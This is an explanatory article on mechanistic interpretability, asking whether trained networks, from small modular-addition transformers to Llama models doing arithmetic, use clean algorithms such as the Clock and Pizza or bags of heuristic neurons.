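# Do neural networks compute with clean algorithms or with many heuristics?

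## What do "algorithm" and "bag of heuristics" mean in a neural network?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match a set of examples. A network can learn to add numbers or play a board game this way without anyone writing down a method. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method from the weights and the activity they produce. Some of its researchers think trained networks contain clean algorithms, which are short procedures that give the right answer on every input in their domain. Others think the networks contain a bag of heuristics, which is a large collection of simple rules that each often favour the right answer, with no single procedure organising them.

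The algorithm taught in school for adding 27 and 38 is to add 7 and 8, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 65. Two cruder heuristics can together produce the same answer. One is that the answer lies between 60 and 69, and the other is that its last digit is 5. Neither heuristic adds the numbers, but 65 is the only number that satisfies both.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped to find simple algorithmic patterns in tiny networks that would carry over to large ones, but they left out the layers of neurons, which they had found much harder to understand. The rival view came from studying those layers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the neurons that four language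 models use for arithmetic and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. They pointed to concurrent work that had reached a similar view of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The phrase spread quickly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong whose title begins "(maybe) a bag of heuristics is all there is", and Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, apply the term to questions such as whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m.

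### From tokens to logits

Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Llama-3-8B, the Meta language model that Nikankin and colleagues studied most closely, has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so "27 + 38 =" is four tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps these vectors as its running state, which researchers usually call the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from the running state and adds the result back in, so the state at any point is the sum of the original vectors and everything that earlier layers have added.

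Two kinds of component add to a token's running state, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head can copy something about "27" into the running state of the "=" sign. Neurons work on one token at a time, and each responds to a particular pattern in the running state. In the first neuron layer of Llama-3-8B, for example, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that is active for numbers ending in 8, which would include 38. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the running state, scaled by its activity, so the output of a neuron layer is a weighted sum, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each a is a neuron's activity and each v its fixed vector.

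After the last layer, the network converts the final token's running state into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then into probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Suppose the right answer is 65, and one neuron adds 2 to the logits of the numbers from 60 to 69 while another adds 2 to the logit of every number that ends in 5. Then 65 has the highest logit, 4, while 108 other numbers below 1,000 have 2 and the rest have 0. But 65 gets a probability of only about 3 per cent, because there are so many other numbers. If each neuron adds 10 instead, 65 gets more than 99 per cent. A network that works this way needs either a few rules that each add a lot to the right logit or many that each add a little.

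Every transformer computes its output by adding up contributions from many components, whether it uses a clean algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Finding many neurons that each make the right answer slightly more likely is therefore not, by itself, evidence against an algorithm.

### Algorithms, heuristics and memorised answers

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) formally defines an algorithm as a graph without loops in which each node computes its value from the nodes that feed into it, and the final output equals the correct answer to the task. For 27 + 38, the nodes would hold the digits of the two numbers, the carry and the digits of the result. This definition is broad enough to include a table that lists every sum with its answer, which is a graph with a single step. A clean algorithm must also have a short description.

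A network that works like the table relies on memorisation, which means storing individual inputs with their answers. A stored entry for "27 + 38 = 65" would not help it with 28 + 38. A heuristic is a simple rule that applies to more inputs. It responds to part of the input and often favours the right answer, but does not itself compute the task. The rule behind "the last digit is 5" responds to ten pairs of final digits, including 7 and 8, so it applies to 1,000 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation, but they also describe heuristics as memorised rules, so the border with memorisation is not sharp.

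### How researchers test what a network does

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. Researchers commonly find circuits by activation patching. They run the network on "27 + 38 =" but replace the activity of one component, such as an attention head, with its activity on "11 + 12 =". If 23 becomes more probable, or 65 less probable, the head matters for the sum. Nikankin and colleagues score each component by averaging those two relative changes, using 100 prompts for each of the four arithmetic operations.

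Ablation is blunter. It switches a component off, or fixes its activity at the average over many inputs, which keeps the usual level but removes anything specific to 27 and 38. Researchers also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to see how much of the network's behaviour the circuit reproduces, a share they call faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take NL, the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, and compute:

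faithfulness = (NL of the circuit alone − NL with everything ablated) / (NL of the whole network − NL with everything ablated)

If NL were 0.2 with everything ablated, 0.9 for the circuit alone and 1 for the whole network, faithfulness would be 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. A high value means the researchers have found the right parts, but they can't infer from it how those parts compute, because a circuit with a faithfulness near 1 could implement either a carrying procedure or a collection of rules.

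A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

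Their alternative, the interchange intervention, bears more directly on algorithms because it uses activation patching to test a proposed one. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a place in the network that might hold one of its intermediate values, and replaces the activity there with the activity from a run on a second input. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the expected output. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that adds 1, 2 and 3, perhaps by adding 1 and 2 first. If the activity at the place thought to hold this partial sum is replaced with activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

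For 27 + 38, the informative intermediate value is the carry. Suppose the second input is 11 + 12, which has no carry. If the chosen place holds the carry, the swap should change the answer from 65 to 55, because the last digit stays 5 and the tens digit becomes 2 + 3. If it holds the range of the answer, the swap should give 25, and if it holds the last digit, the swap should give 63.

One such swap is weak evidence that the algorithm describes the network. Geiger and colleagues accept that it does only if the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs. Trained networks seldom fully meet that standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. This accuracy is meaningful only when compared with chance, which is 0.5 in the two-way comparisons that Sasaki and colleagues study.

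A value can also lie along directions in the running state rather than in a single neuron or head. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses distributed alignment search to look for the directions along which a swap works best. One swap takes the month from a question about October and puts it into "two months after April"; the model should then answer December.

### Two definitions of a heuristic

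Nikankin and colleagues and Sasaki and colleagues both write of a bag of heuristics, but they define its contents differently.

In the arithmetic study, a neuron implements a heuristic when it activates for a pattern in the numbers and either raises the logits of answers that fit the pattern or supplies a feature for later layers. Nikankin and colleagues found the patterns by inspecting the neurons. In some patterns, an operand or the result lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder on division, or matches a digit pattern such as "ends in 5". In others, the two operands are equal or, in division, the result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers. To match a neuron to a pattern, they listed all the prompts that fit the pattern and an equal number of prompts on which the neuron had the strongest effect, and accepted the match if at least 60 per cent of the two lists coincided.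 This is a fairly loose criterion, and one neuron can match several patterns. The definition does not require a heuristic to make errors. A neuron that raised the logits of all numbers ending in 5 exactly when the sum ends in 5 would still count as a heuristic.

Sasaki and colleagues call a simple rule for choosing the larger of two quantities a heuristic if it gives the wrong answer for at least one pair. "Choose the larger numeral" is a heuristic because it picks 110 cm over 1.2 m. "Choose the larger unit" gets that pair right but wrongly picks 0.5 m over 110 cm, so it is a heuristic too. Aggregation then means a weighted sum of such cues, A = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, that accounts for the network's preference. They caution that such a sum is a high-level description and does not uniquely identify the mechanism inside the network. Nikankin and colleagues do claim to have found the mechanism, neuron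 by neuron.

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A comparison has two possible answers, so a rule that picks one can be wrong, whereas a rule about a sum can be true but incomplete. For example, "the answer ends in 5" is true for 27 + 38 but doesn't give the full sum.

Under the formal definition, a sum of heuristics can also make no errors. The exact rule for comparing two quantities adds the logarithm of the ratio of the numerals to the logarithm of the ratio of the units and uses the sign of the total. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, these terms are about 1.96 and −2, so the total is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is longer. Each term alone is a heuristic by the definition of Sasaki and colleagues, but their sum with equal weights is the exact rule. The evidence Sasaki and colleagues give for heuristics in language models is instead that coarse versions of the terms, such as which numeral is larger,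 predicted the models' preferences better than the exact total did.

### Properties that the dispute runs together

The phrase "clean algorithm" suggests a method that is exact, general, compact, unified and easy to read, and "bag of heuristics" suggests one that is none of these. But a method can have some of these properties without the others, as three ways of adding two numbers below 100 show.

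| Method | Exactness | Generality | Compactness | Independent parts | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Exact | Numbers of any length | 100 single-digit sums and a rule for the carry | Few, and they depend on one another | High for anyone who learned it at school |
| Stored table | Exact | None beyond the table | 10,000 entries | 10,000, one for each sum | Each entry is plain, but there is no method to read |
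| Range and last-digit rules | Depends on how well the rules overlap | As far as the ranges reach | Between the other two | Many, several for each sum | Varies from rule to rule |

A network can compute exact answers from inexact parts. A neuron that is active for sums from 58 to 71 is a poor detector of the sixties, but combined with a signal that the sum ends in 5, it identifies 65, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Ablation can also break only part of a single organised procedure. Removing the carry would give wrong answers for the 45 per cent of sums in the table that need one, so 27 + 38 would come out as 55, but 21 + 34 would still be correct. Legibility depends on the reader as well as the network, because a method is legible when people can express it in concepts they already have. An exact, compact method in unfamiliar terms could be as hard to read as a large set of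 rules.

Algorithms and bags of heuristics are therefore better seen as ends of a range, and one network may contain both. When Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the model above, names the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14. Feucht and colleagues traced that sum to 28 neurons that also serve ordinary addition, weekdays and hours. This procedure is general and compact, but its neurons fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum's position in a cycle of a particular length, such as ten for the last digit. The model also answers only 82 per cent of the month questions correctly when the step is a year or less, often because it fails to turn a correct sum back into a month.

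## What does a cleanly reverse-engineered network look like?

The month questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers are examples of modular addition, in which a sum wraps around at a fixed number, such as 12 for months. The model learned this as a tiny part of learning to predict text, but researchers can also train a small network only on modular addition. For this task, they know the right answer for every possible input, and the network is small enough that they can study all its weights.

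Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The total wraps round at 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly, which it could not have done by memorising the training sums. Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's procedure from its weights, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

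### The Clock algorithm for 55 + 71

The network's embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, places the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/113 = 3.19 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock face with 113 hours. So 55 lies at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees.

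Adding the numbers now means adding their angles. The total is 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, and 13 lies at 41.4 degrees. Wrapping at 113 needs no separate step because a full turn returns to the same point.

The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. These are about (−1.00, 0.08) for 55 and (−0.69, −0.72) for 71. The attention heads and neurons combine them using the standard identities for the sum of two angles x and y:

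cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0.69 + 0.06 = 0.75

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = −0.06 + 0.72 = 0.66

The point (0.75, 0.66) is at 41.4 degrees. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score equals 0.75 times the cosine of c's angle plus 0.66 times its sine, so the output weights can compute it as a weighted sum. It is highest at c = 13, where it equals 1.

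But 12 and 14 are only 3.19 degrees away from 13, so they score 0.998. To give 13 a probability of 99 per cent, the network would have to multiply these scores by more than 3,000. A different frequency only changes which numbers score almost as high as 13. With k = 14, the scores of 12 and 14 fall to 0.712, but 5 and 21 now score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

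| Candidate answer | k = 1 alone | k = 14 alone | Sum of the network's five frequencies, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 12 and 14 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 5 and 21 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 29 and 110 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak at the right answer, 13, while at any other number at least some of them are low. The highest-scoring wrong answers in the sum, 29 and 110, are now 2.41 below 13, and multiplying the scores by 4 is enough to give 13 a probability of more than 99 per cent.

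### How Nanda and colleagues tested the account

The analysis began with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were sizeable in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' combined activity along each direction.

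Most individual neurons were nearly as simple. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from waves of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. For example, the 44 neurons with frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency.

These are all observations of structure, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's computation and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is low when the right answers get high probability. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised it considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the parts the account leaves out were slightly harmful noise. When they instead deleted the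 ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the neuron layer computes but not how its neurons compute it. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and it isn't obvious how such neurons produce products of cosines. Zhong and colleagues described the neuron layer of a related network by running every input through it, but the resulting list of inputs and outputs is no shorter than what it explains.

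### The phases of grokking

The network fitted its training pairs early but answered the other pairs badly for thousands more passes through the data, before its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could go back to earlier versions and measure how far the algorithm had developed. They calculated a restricted loss, computed with only those five frequencies kept in the logits, and an excluded loss, computed on the training pairs with only those five removed.

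They divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to pass 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss both fell. The network was fitting its training pairs without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network increasingly depended on the Clock even for pairs it had already fitted. The loss on unseen pairs stayed flat.
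- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly, as did the total size of the weights. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights and so removed the memorised answers once the cheaper circuit could replace them.

For about 8,000 training passes, the network contained both memorised answers and a growing algorithm, but its accuracy on unseen pairs did not reflect the algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive measures of this kind of progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when accuracy on unseen pairs would jump.

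### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different procedure. Their standard transformer behaved like a Clock. In another version they fixed the attention, so that the heads gave every token the same weight whatever the input. Its embedding also placed the numbers on circles, but its scores followed another formula. With w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus, the two are:

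Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza network averages the two points instead of rotating one by the other. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends only on the sum of the two angles. Each possible answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and the network finds the slice that contains the midpoint. The midpoint's angle is half the sum, so a final step must double it. Neurons can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t for every t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. A Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easier.

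The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint falls near the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. On the circle with k = 1 modulo 113, the factor is 0.90 for 55 + 71 but only 0.014 for 55 + 111, so all the scores for 55 + 111 are close to zero. With k = 14, the factor for 55 + 111 is 0.98. Using several circles therefore makes up for the pairs that each one handles poorly, as well as sharpening the peak.

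Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas' differing predictions by keeping only one circle of the embedding at a time. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. That network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, whereas the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Clock formula's 75 per cent shows that the wrong formula can still fit fairly well. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a set of Clock waves explained 81 per cent of the variance of an artificial Pizza, and the Pizza's waves did equally well on an artificial Clock.

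Zhong and colleagues then varied how strongly attention depended on the input, from not at all to fully. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as this dependence increased, and wider networks switched later. Some seemed to combine the two. But Clock and Pizza describe a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34 per cent had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and among deeper ones 6 to 12 per cent did. The other embeddings included lines and more complicated curves, which they left for later work.

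### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an identity element, and an inverse for every element. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, in which combining two reorderings means applying one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use one algorithm for every group. The network turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices for a and b. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the product by the inverse of c's matrix and scores c by how close the result is to the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm is the Clock.

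They supported this with a network trained on the 120 permutations. Two of the sets of matrices allowed by the theory accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Keeping only the parts of the logits that those two sets accounted for cut the loss on unseen pairs of permutations by 70 per cent.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up but found no evidence that the neurons multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a permutation is even or odd. Most neurons responded to cosets, which for permutations are sets such as "all those with 1 in fifth place". One neuron they describe combines two numbers, the one that the right-hand permutation has in fifth place and the position of 1 in the left-hand permutation. When the two numbers match, for example when both are 3, the combined permutation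 has 1 in fifth place. The neuron's weights turn the two numbers into values that cancel exactly when they match, so the neuron is active only when the combined permutation does not have 1 in fifth place. Twenty-five facts of this kind, each about whether a particular number is in a particular place, identify the combined permutation.

Stander and colleagues support their account with interventions as well as patterns. If a neuron detects a match by cancellation, positive and negative mismatches should count equally, but ReLU discards the negative ones. They replaced ReLU with the absolute value in the trained networks, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell by a factor of millions, which they argue the matrix account does not predict. The matrix account could still be right about the logits, because they proved that counting shared cosets yields scores that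 correlate with those it predicts, but the two accounts describe different steps for computing them. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a further description, the "ρ-set circuit", and tested it with compact proofs.

### Are the solutions one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock, Pizza and the other modular-addition solutions are versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets you find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two share no factor greater than 1. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in the coset 3, 10, 17, … and in the coset 10, 23, 36, …, and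 10 is the only number below 91 in both.

Since 113 is prime, it has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. On the circle for k = 14, adjacent numbers differ by 8 modulo 113, so the nearest to 13 are 5 and 21, followed by 110 and 29. On the circle for k = 35, they differ by 42, so the nearest are 55 and 84. A neuron with frequency 14 might be active for sums near 13 on the first circle, and a neuron with frequency 35 for sums near 13 on the second. Each neuron leaves many candidates, but the sets overlap strongly only at 13.

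They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random for modulus n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The required number of frequencies grows as O(log n). For n = 113, 12 random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a gap of at least half the maximum score, and 4 have at least an even chance of giving a gap of at least a tenth. Fewer can be enough, since the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found give a gap of 2.41 out of 5, or 48 per cent, when equally weighted.

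McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks as they increased the modulus over several orders of magnitude. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely for Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns about n/2 frequencies for modulus n, or 56 for modulus 113. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

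The unification assumes what they call simple neurons, whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency, and whose effect on the logits is a wave in c of that frequency. This description fit the first layer well across the architectures they trained, and replacing neurons with fitted waves generally kept accuracy at 100 per cent. It was less accurate in narrow networks, where some neurons mixed in a second frequency, and in later transformer layers, where neurons also carried waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues had fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs rather than sums of waves to their inputs. Both fits can be good because ReLU creates product terms from a sum.

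In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not arise naturally. They examined the inputs to the neurons of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. These inputs formed a filled disc, as sums of two points on a circle do, and were nearly identical to those of the published Pizza network. Hundreds of other networks showed the same similarity. However, this evidence comes from largely the same group as the unification and relies on the same model of neurons, and others, including *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), still describe the standard network as a Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks also looked like Clocks by Zhong and colleagues' measure, which is how little the right answer's logit depends on a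 − b. A network could have disc-shaped neuron inputs and still look like a Clock by this measure, because the measure concerns the output and the disc concerns an earlier stage.

### "The algorithm" depends on the level of description

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links that programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm when described this abstractly, but different algorithms when described by their formulas. Which description is useful depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The approximate theorem predicts how many frequencies a network needs as the modulus grows. Pizza's formula, unlike the theorem, predicts that a Pizza cut down to one circle will fail when its inputs are on opposite sides.

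The order in which researchers list the numbers also matters. Earlier work on modular multiplication reported that networks use all frequencies, without the sparse structure seen in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the learned method as a Clock on exponents. Multiplying powers of the same number amounts to adding their exponents, which the Clock can do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

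Even a network that does modular addition looks like a collection of partial rules when viewed one neuron at a time. A neuron with frequency 14 that is active for sums near 13, 5 and 21 on its circle and raises the logits of those answers is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' definition. The network has dozens of neurons for that frequency alone, and their effects add up to one term of the Clock formula.

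## Do language models do arithmetic with many small rules?

A language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text, so its partial rules may not combine as neatly as those of a network trained only on modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts had the form "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and single-token answers. They did not train the models further on arithmetic, and they searched for the circuit using only prompts that a model answered correctly.

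Llama-3-8B answered 95 per cent of the arithmetic prompts correctly, while Pythia-6.9B averaged 43 per cent and GPT-J 37 per cent. The two older models did best at division, where rounding down makes 0 the right answer to half the questions.

### The circuit for 226 − 68

In Llama-3-8B, the first neuron layer adds features to each number. For example, some of its neurons respond to numbers above 100, and others to numbers near 17 or 170. Three attention heads then each copy one part of the question (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the "=" sign. Neuron layers work on this combined information from layer 16 onwards, and probes could read the answer accurately only from that layer on.

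Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Nikankin and colleagues then kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later neuron layers, about 1.5 per cent, and fixed the rest at their average activity. Faithfulness stayed high, so only 3,200 neurons were left to explain for each operation. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it.

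### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands and checked which numbers' logits the neuron raises. Direct heuristics depend on both operands and raise the logits of answers, while indirect heuristics depend on one operand and often supply features for later layers.

| Rule type | Example from Llama-3-8B | Numbers it favours most | Kind |
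|---|---|---|---|
| Result in a range | Subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 | Numbers from 150 to 180 | Direct |
| Remainder of the result | Subtractions with a result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 | Direct |
| Equal operands | A number minus itself | 0 | Direct |
| Operand in a range | Additions with a first operand from 0 to 50 | 922, 169, 322, 258 | Indirect |

The first neuron in the table is active for 226 − 68 = 158. Suppose three more rules of the types they found also apply: the tens digit of the result is 5, the result has remainder 3 when divided by 5, and the result is even. The neuron's rule and the tens-digit rule together leave 150 to 159. The remainder rule narrows these to 153 and 158, and only 158 is even.

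As with 27 + 38, the network adds up boosts instead of eliminating candidates in order. If each rule adds 1 to the logits of the numbers that fit it, 158 gains 4, sixteen other numbers below 1,000 (including 153, 168 and 258) gain 3, and 158 has a probability of less than 2 per cent. If six neurons implement each rule and each neuron adds 1, 158 gains 24, those sixteen numbers gain 18, and the probability of 158 rises to about 96 per cent.

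Using the 60 per cent overlap criterion, Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type. They found no clear pattern in the remaining neurons they inspected. The labels are approximate even for the neurons that match. One addition neuron most strongly favours the ten numbers from 250 to 259, but its labels are "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "tens digit 5". Because nobody knows the true labels, they set the 60 per cent threshold by estimating by hand how many false matches and misses each value produced.

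### Switching the rules off

A neuron that matches a pattern may not affect the model's answer, so two ablation experiments tested whether these neurons do. The first switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, such as "the first operand is even", and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit, but the average drop there was only 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. One reason is that many neurons don't activate on some of the prompts their rule should cover. The other is that several unrelated rules support each answer, so the rest can often compensate when one is removed.

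In the second experiment, the researchers therefore started from the prompt. For 226 − 68, for example, they listed the heuristics that the operands and result satisfy and switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply to the prompt. The effect appeared in all four models and was strongest in the two Llama models.

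This is good evidence that the numbers in a prompt predict which neurons the model needs, but weaker evidence that those neurons form a disorganised bag of heuristics. For direct heuristics, the matching procedure already ranks prompts by how much a neuron raises the logit of the right answer, so accuracy unsurprisingly falls when those neurons are turned off. A carrying procedure with separate neurons for each digit would also lose accuracy in this experiment.

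Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong, which was the opposite of what they suspected. The heuristic neurons added slightly more to the right answer's logit on the prompts the model got right. The researchers conclude that the rules fail by promoting the right answer too weakly. But the difference is small, and the measure leaves out how much the same neurons raise the logits of wrong answers, which also affects which answer the model gives.

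### The rules during training

The small networks that learned modular addition first memorised the answers to their training sums and later replaced the memorised answers with a general circuit. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar replacement in Pythia-6.9B, using published copies saved throughout its training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, when the earliest copy with good arithmetic performance was saved, to the end of training at step 143,000.

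The share of the final heuristic neurons already in place rose steadily during training. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Switching off 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that applied to a prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of a separate mechanism that the heuristics later displaced.

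The analysis can't rule out a different mechanism before step 23,000. The model it follows, Pythia-6.9B, also never became good at arithmetic. By the end of training it answers only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions correctly. Llama-3-8B, which answers about 97 per cent of both correctly, could have developed differently.

### Rules that may be parts of a procedure

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the heuristic types themselves, based on patterns that people can recognise. A neuron that computes something less familiar would either go unlabelled or get the closest available label. They also note that their models process "226" as a single token, whereas the written method for subtraction needs separate digits. Models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

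Another problem is that the experiments treat the rules as an unordered set. The written method for 226 − 68 borrows from the tens to get 8 in the units, borrows from the hundreds to get 5 in the tens, and leaves 1 in the hundreds. Suppose neurons in layer 18 detected the borrow and neurons in layer 25 used it. Both groups could match simple patterns, and ablating either would damage the answer, but a list of rule types would not show that the second group uses the first group's output. Indirect heuristics already imply some order of this kind.

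*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers some support for this possibility. It describes separate circuits in Llama-3-8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and examines the 20 neurons in each layer from 15 to 24 whose activity best distinguishes each digit. Many of these neurons follow the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had called heuristics. For example, a neuron that favours results from 200 to 290 nearly fixes the hundreds digit, and one that favours results that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5 narrows the units digit to 4 or 9. The heuristic neurons may therefore be rough single-neuron versions of digit-by-digit steps. The inspection was small and qualitative, so it shows that both descriptions can fit the same neurons, but not which is right. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier findings that language models use Fourier features, which represent a number by its position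 on circles, but consider them one part of a larger mechanism.

### Symbols, word problems and code

If the rules are part of how a model calculates, they should also apply when the same calculation appears in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models by writing each calculation as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. Accuracy varied widely with the form. Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in word problems.

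They ranked the neurons separately for each form, using 100 correctly answered prompts per operation. The three rankings overlapped most in about the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as lower-ranked neurons were included. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers nearly restored the full model's faithfulness when the shared neurons were taken from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

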